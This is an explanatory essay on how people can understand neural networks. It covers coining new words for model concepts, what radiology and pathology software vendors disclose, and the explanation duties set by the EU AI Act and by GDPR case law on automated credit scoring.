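Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept may need a new term. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue more generally that people should coin words for machine concepts and teach models words for human ones. Kim also worked on the chess study.

One of their reasons for coining new words is that familiar names mislead. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded everyone that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody had yet worked out. This precaution is sensible, since cages scored high on a network's "animal" dimension. A word also has to be reusable, so it should be less detailed than a list of weights but more informative than "thing".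 It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. The model has an embedding for every word in its vocabulary. They added a new word and trained only its embedding, using prompts that contained the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They kept all other weights fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

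Two of their words taught Gemma to do something people wanted. Gemma had always missed the required length when asked for answers of several hundred words, but with a new word for "ensure" it often succeeded. Another word, for variety, made Gemma's guesses of a number from 1 to 9 much more varied. Without it, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number.

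Only one experiment took a concept from the machine to people. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma rates as good. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. Someone who reads these examples might guess that the word means something like "enthusiastic, and not a refusal". But the ratings measure Gemma's behaviour, so they don't show whether that reader could predict how Gemma would rate a new answer.

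It is also debatable how often new words are necessary. "Tumour cells among fat" and "darker around the optic disc" use ordinary words, and they were enough to start teaching from. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Chess is better evidence for their view, since Schut and colleagues could describe one concept only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would hardly help anyone find the right move. But the grandmasters improved by studying examples, without any word for the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite this as proof that the concepts were alien but learnable. The study can't prove that, because it had only four players and no control group.

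A more serious objection, which Hewitt and colleagues concede, is that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as knowing what it means. The people who learned the tumour-adipose feature applied the term correctly to about 90% of patches, but none of them could say why the feature predicts death. A name may even hide this gap by making what is so far only a correlation sound like a causal explanation, as in "Her prognosis is poor because she has the tumour-adipose feature."

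What-if questions would reveal this gap. A chess player could say whether a plan would still work with a pawn on another square, then check at the board. But pathologists can't tell by looking at more slides whether the cancer would spread more slowly without the fat cells.

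## Explanations in deployed systems and in law

A doctor can ask what-if questions about a neural network only if her software can answer them. What she can learn about the network therefore depends on which tools companies sell and what the law requires those companies to explain.

### Public documents on radiology software

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined what companies publish about 14 radiology products. All 14 had the CE mark that permits sale in the EU and belonged to a medium-to-high risk class, which covers software that may influence decisions with serious consequences for a patient. The researchers searched the companies' websites, open-access papers with a co-author from the company, and EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. They looked for answers to 55 questions and gave one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial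 one. The products got between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%.

Six of the 14 products explained their outputs to users. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, was the only one whose company had published a check of whether the explanation marked the right place. Such a check is useful, although a mark in the right place can still be as ambiguous as the heatmap of the red sports car. None of the companies had published an analysis of how uncertain their product's predictions were, which could help a radiologist decide when to look again.

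Much of the missing information concerned the conditions under which a product works. Seven products had no public information about their training data, so a hospital could not tell whether its patients and scanners resembled those in the data. Only four products appeared in EUDAMED, and only one of those entries contained a warning. The warning was that a qualified professional should give the final diagnosis, but it included no guidance on how that professional could recognise a mistake.

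The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of a product or its explanations. They also depend heavily on whether a company had published research, since products with a paper scored at least 22.7% and those without one at most 11.8%. One researcher scored the products after spending up to ten minutes on each company's website in early 2023. Customers and regulators may receive documents that the public does not, so some of the other eight products may also have explained their outputs. The sample is also small, as over 200 radiology products carry the CE mark, according to *How AI should be used in radiology*. Audits have since covered other markets. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined products approved in Japan.

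An audit of documents cannot show whether radiologists use an explanation, but software logs could show how often they open it, and an observer in the reading room could see whether they change a diagnosis afterwards. This matters because people often ignore features of a display. In the experiment with sparrows, about a third of the people who could change the model's concepts never did. Neither logs nor observation would show whether a radiologist had understood the explanation.

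### Counting stained nuclei

In pathology, the explanation people need depends on what they are doing. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* distinguishes three groups. A pathologist examining a slide has to decide whether to rely on the software's result. Laboratory quality staff need information about the training and test data to judge whether the software will work with their stains and scanners. Medical researchers want to know whether a pattern the network found has a causal role in the disease.

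The paper's main example for pathologists is software that measures Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells. The Ki-67 index is the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that stain for this protein, and doctors use it to judge how fast a cancer is growing. The software should mark every tumour nucleus on the slide as positive or negative and compute the index from these marks. The pathologist should be able to click on a nucleus to correct its mark.

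Suppose the software marks 500 tumour nuclei, 100 of them positive, and reports an index of 20%. The pathologist notices that 25 of the positive nuclei belong to immune cells and removes them, which lowers the index to $75/475 \approx 16\%$. She still can't see why the network mistook immune cells for tumour, but she can check the result because the marks show which nuclei the software counted. A heatmap would help her much less, because different methods often produce different heatmaps for the same image, and a pathologist usually can't tell which method made hers or where it fails.

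A map of the network's uncertainty can show her which areas are worth checking, and what-if questions become useful when she and the software disagree. The paper recommends that explanations appear on request, so they don't slow down her main work. It doesn't examine how many commercial products follow these proposals.

Explanations also matter before a product reaches the laboratory. Under the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which covers software that analyses tissue slides for diagnosis, manufacturers must provide evidence of three things. Scientific validity means the output has a proven link to the disease or bodily state in question. Analytical performance means the software computes its output reliably across the whole range of intended use, including different stains and scanners. Clinical performance is how well the software does in studies where medical experts use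 it.

Müller, Holzinger and colleagues argued in 2022 that the first kind of evidence requires explainability and causability, and *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* adopts their view. For Ki-67, a manufacturer can cite existing research on the index but also has to show that the software counts stained tumour nuclei, which the marks on the slide make visible. The harder case is the network that predicts survival from colorectal cancer slides and led researchers to the tumour-adipose feature. For this network, the paper calls for independent studies of whether tumour cells among fat predict survival.

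The paper overstates the problem when it says that a black box's scientific validity is impossible to demonstrate. The survival network's scores predicted deaths in two further groups of patients, and researchers could have shown this without knowing about the fat feature. Studying that feature would not fully validate the network either, because the scores also depend on other things. But an explanation gives other scientists a specific claim to test, and it can reveal that a network relies on the scanner or the date the slide was prepared. It is open to interpretation whether the regulation requires an explanation as well as a proven statistical link.

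### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, such as the company that develops a diagnostic program, from the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. The European Commission publishes the current text article by article.

*Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. These rules would fill many of the gaps that Fehr and colleagues found, but only for deployers, because Article 13 doesn't require the provider to publish the instructions. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that a system without this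 ability complies, as long as deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

*Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people who oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases part of this as a requirement that overseers "should be able to understand" the system. On that reading, a regulator could check compliance by testing whether some overseers understand it. On a narrower reading, the provider only has to supply the means of understanding, such as a manual and an interface, and a doctor who misreads the output has failed to use them. The article does not specify a test that would settle the matter.

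Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed both in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The law firm Cobalt gives creditworthiness assessment as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of Annex I products.

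Some medical products may escape these duties for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore still be using one of today's radiology products in 2031 without Articles 13 and 14 ever having applied to it. The Commission may also limit these duties where the law on medical devices already gives equivalent protection.

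The same regulation weakened a duty that was more closely tied to what people actually know. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The old duty referred to a level that somebody might have measured, although it would not have shown whether a pathologist understood a particular explanation either.

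*Article 86* gives the patient or customer a separate right. If a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most patients can't use this right against a hospital because medical devices fall under Annex I, though some systems may be on both lists.

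Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A bank might therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. The article also doesn't define what makes an explanation meaningful. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The EU's highest court had already taken a similar view of an older right, in a dispute over a phone contract.

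### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so it is understandable that she wanted an explanation.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK neither this information nor adequate reasons for withholding it. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what exactly the company had to do.

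The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

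Even a very simple formula shows why. Suppose a company computes

$$S = 500 + 3a - 80m,$$

where $a$ is an applicant's age and $m$ the number of times she has moved house in the past three years, and rejects anyone who scores below 550. A 40-year-old with one move on file scores 540. The formula alone doesn't tell her that the limit is 550 or that the company has a move on file, which may be an error. She learns much more from the statement that she would have scored 620 and passed if the file had contained no move. If she hasn't moved, she now knows what to dispute.

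The company could also truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had been four years older, since her score would then have been 552. This counts as a what-if explanation but gives her nothing to check or change. So a court that wants people to be able to challenge decisions has to consider which variations a company chooses to report, as well as whether they are correct.

What-if explanations describe how a program decides, so they suit credit decisions better than diagnoses. CK needed facts about the program that had rejected her, whereas a patient mostly needs facts about her disease.

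Dun & Bradstreet can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that normally deny access when a trade secret is involved. It left CK's own case to the court in Vienna.

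### Duties to inform and duties to be understood

These rules differ in whose understanding they are meant to serve.

| Rule | Who must act | Who benefits | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | An interpretable output and clear instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, partly through the deployer | Overseers, such as doctors | The means to understand, interpret and override the system |
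| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | The company responsible for the data | The person affected | An account of which data it used and how, in a form she can understand |
| Regulation on diagnostic devices | Manufacturer | Laboratories and patients | Evidence of scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance |

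Article 13 mostly concerns the system and its documents, and an inspector could check much of it at a desk. Article 14 and the judgment on credit scoring come closer to causability, because each refers to what a particular recipient should be able to understand. But neither requires anyone to test whether that person does understand it. A judge can read an explanation and decide whether an ordinary applicant could follow it, without questioning CK. That is a sensible way to settle a dispute, though judges may misjudge what other people find clear.

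American policy refers to users' understanding even more directly. An action plan by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, called for transparency "to ensure that users understand the benefits, risks, and limitations" of devices that use AI. But Fehr and colleagues describe this understanding as an aim, not a legal duty, and report that US law did not oblige manufacturers to give the public information about their products.

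Among the European rules, the requirement for evidence of clinical performance comes closest to testing whether users understand the software, since experts have to use it in a study. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* adds that such studies should evaluate how well the interface supports medical decisions. But pathologists who simply accept good advice will also become more accurate, so a study can succeed without anyone understanding the software. A manufacturer could test understanding at little extra cost by also asking the participants to predict which new slides the software will misread.
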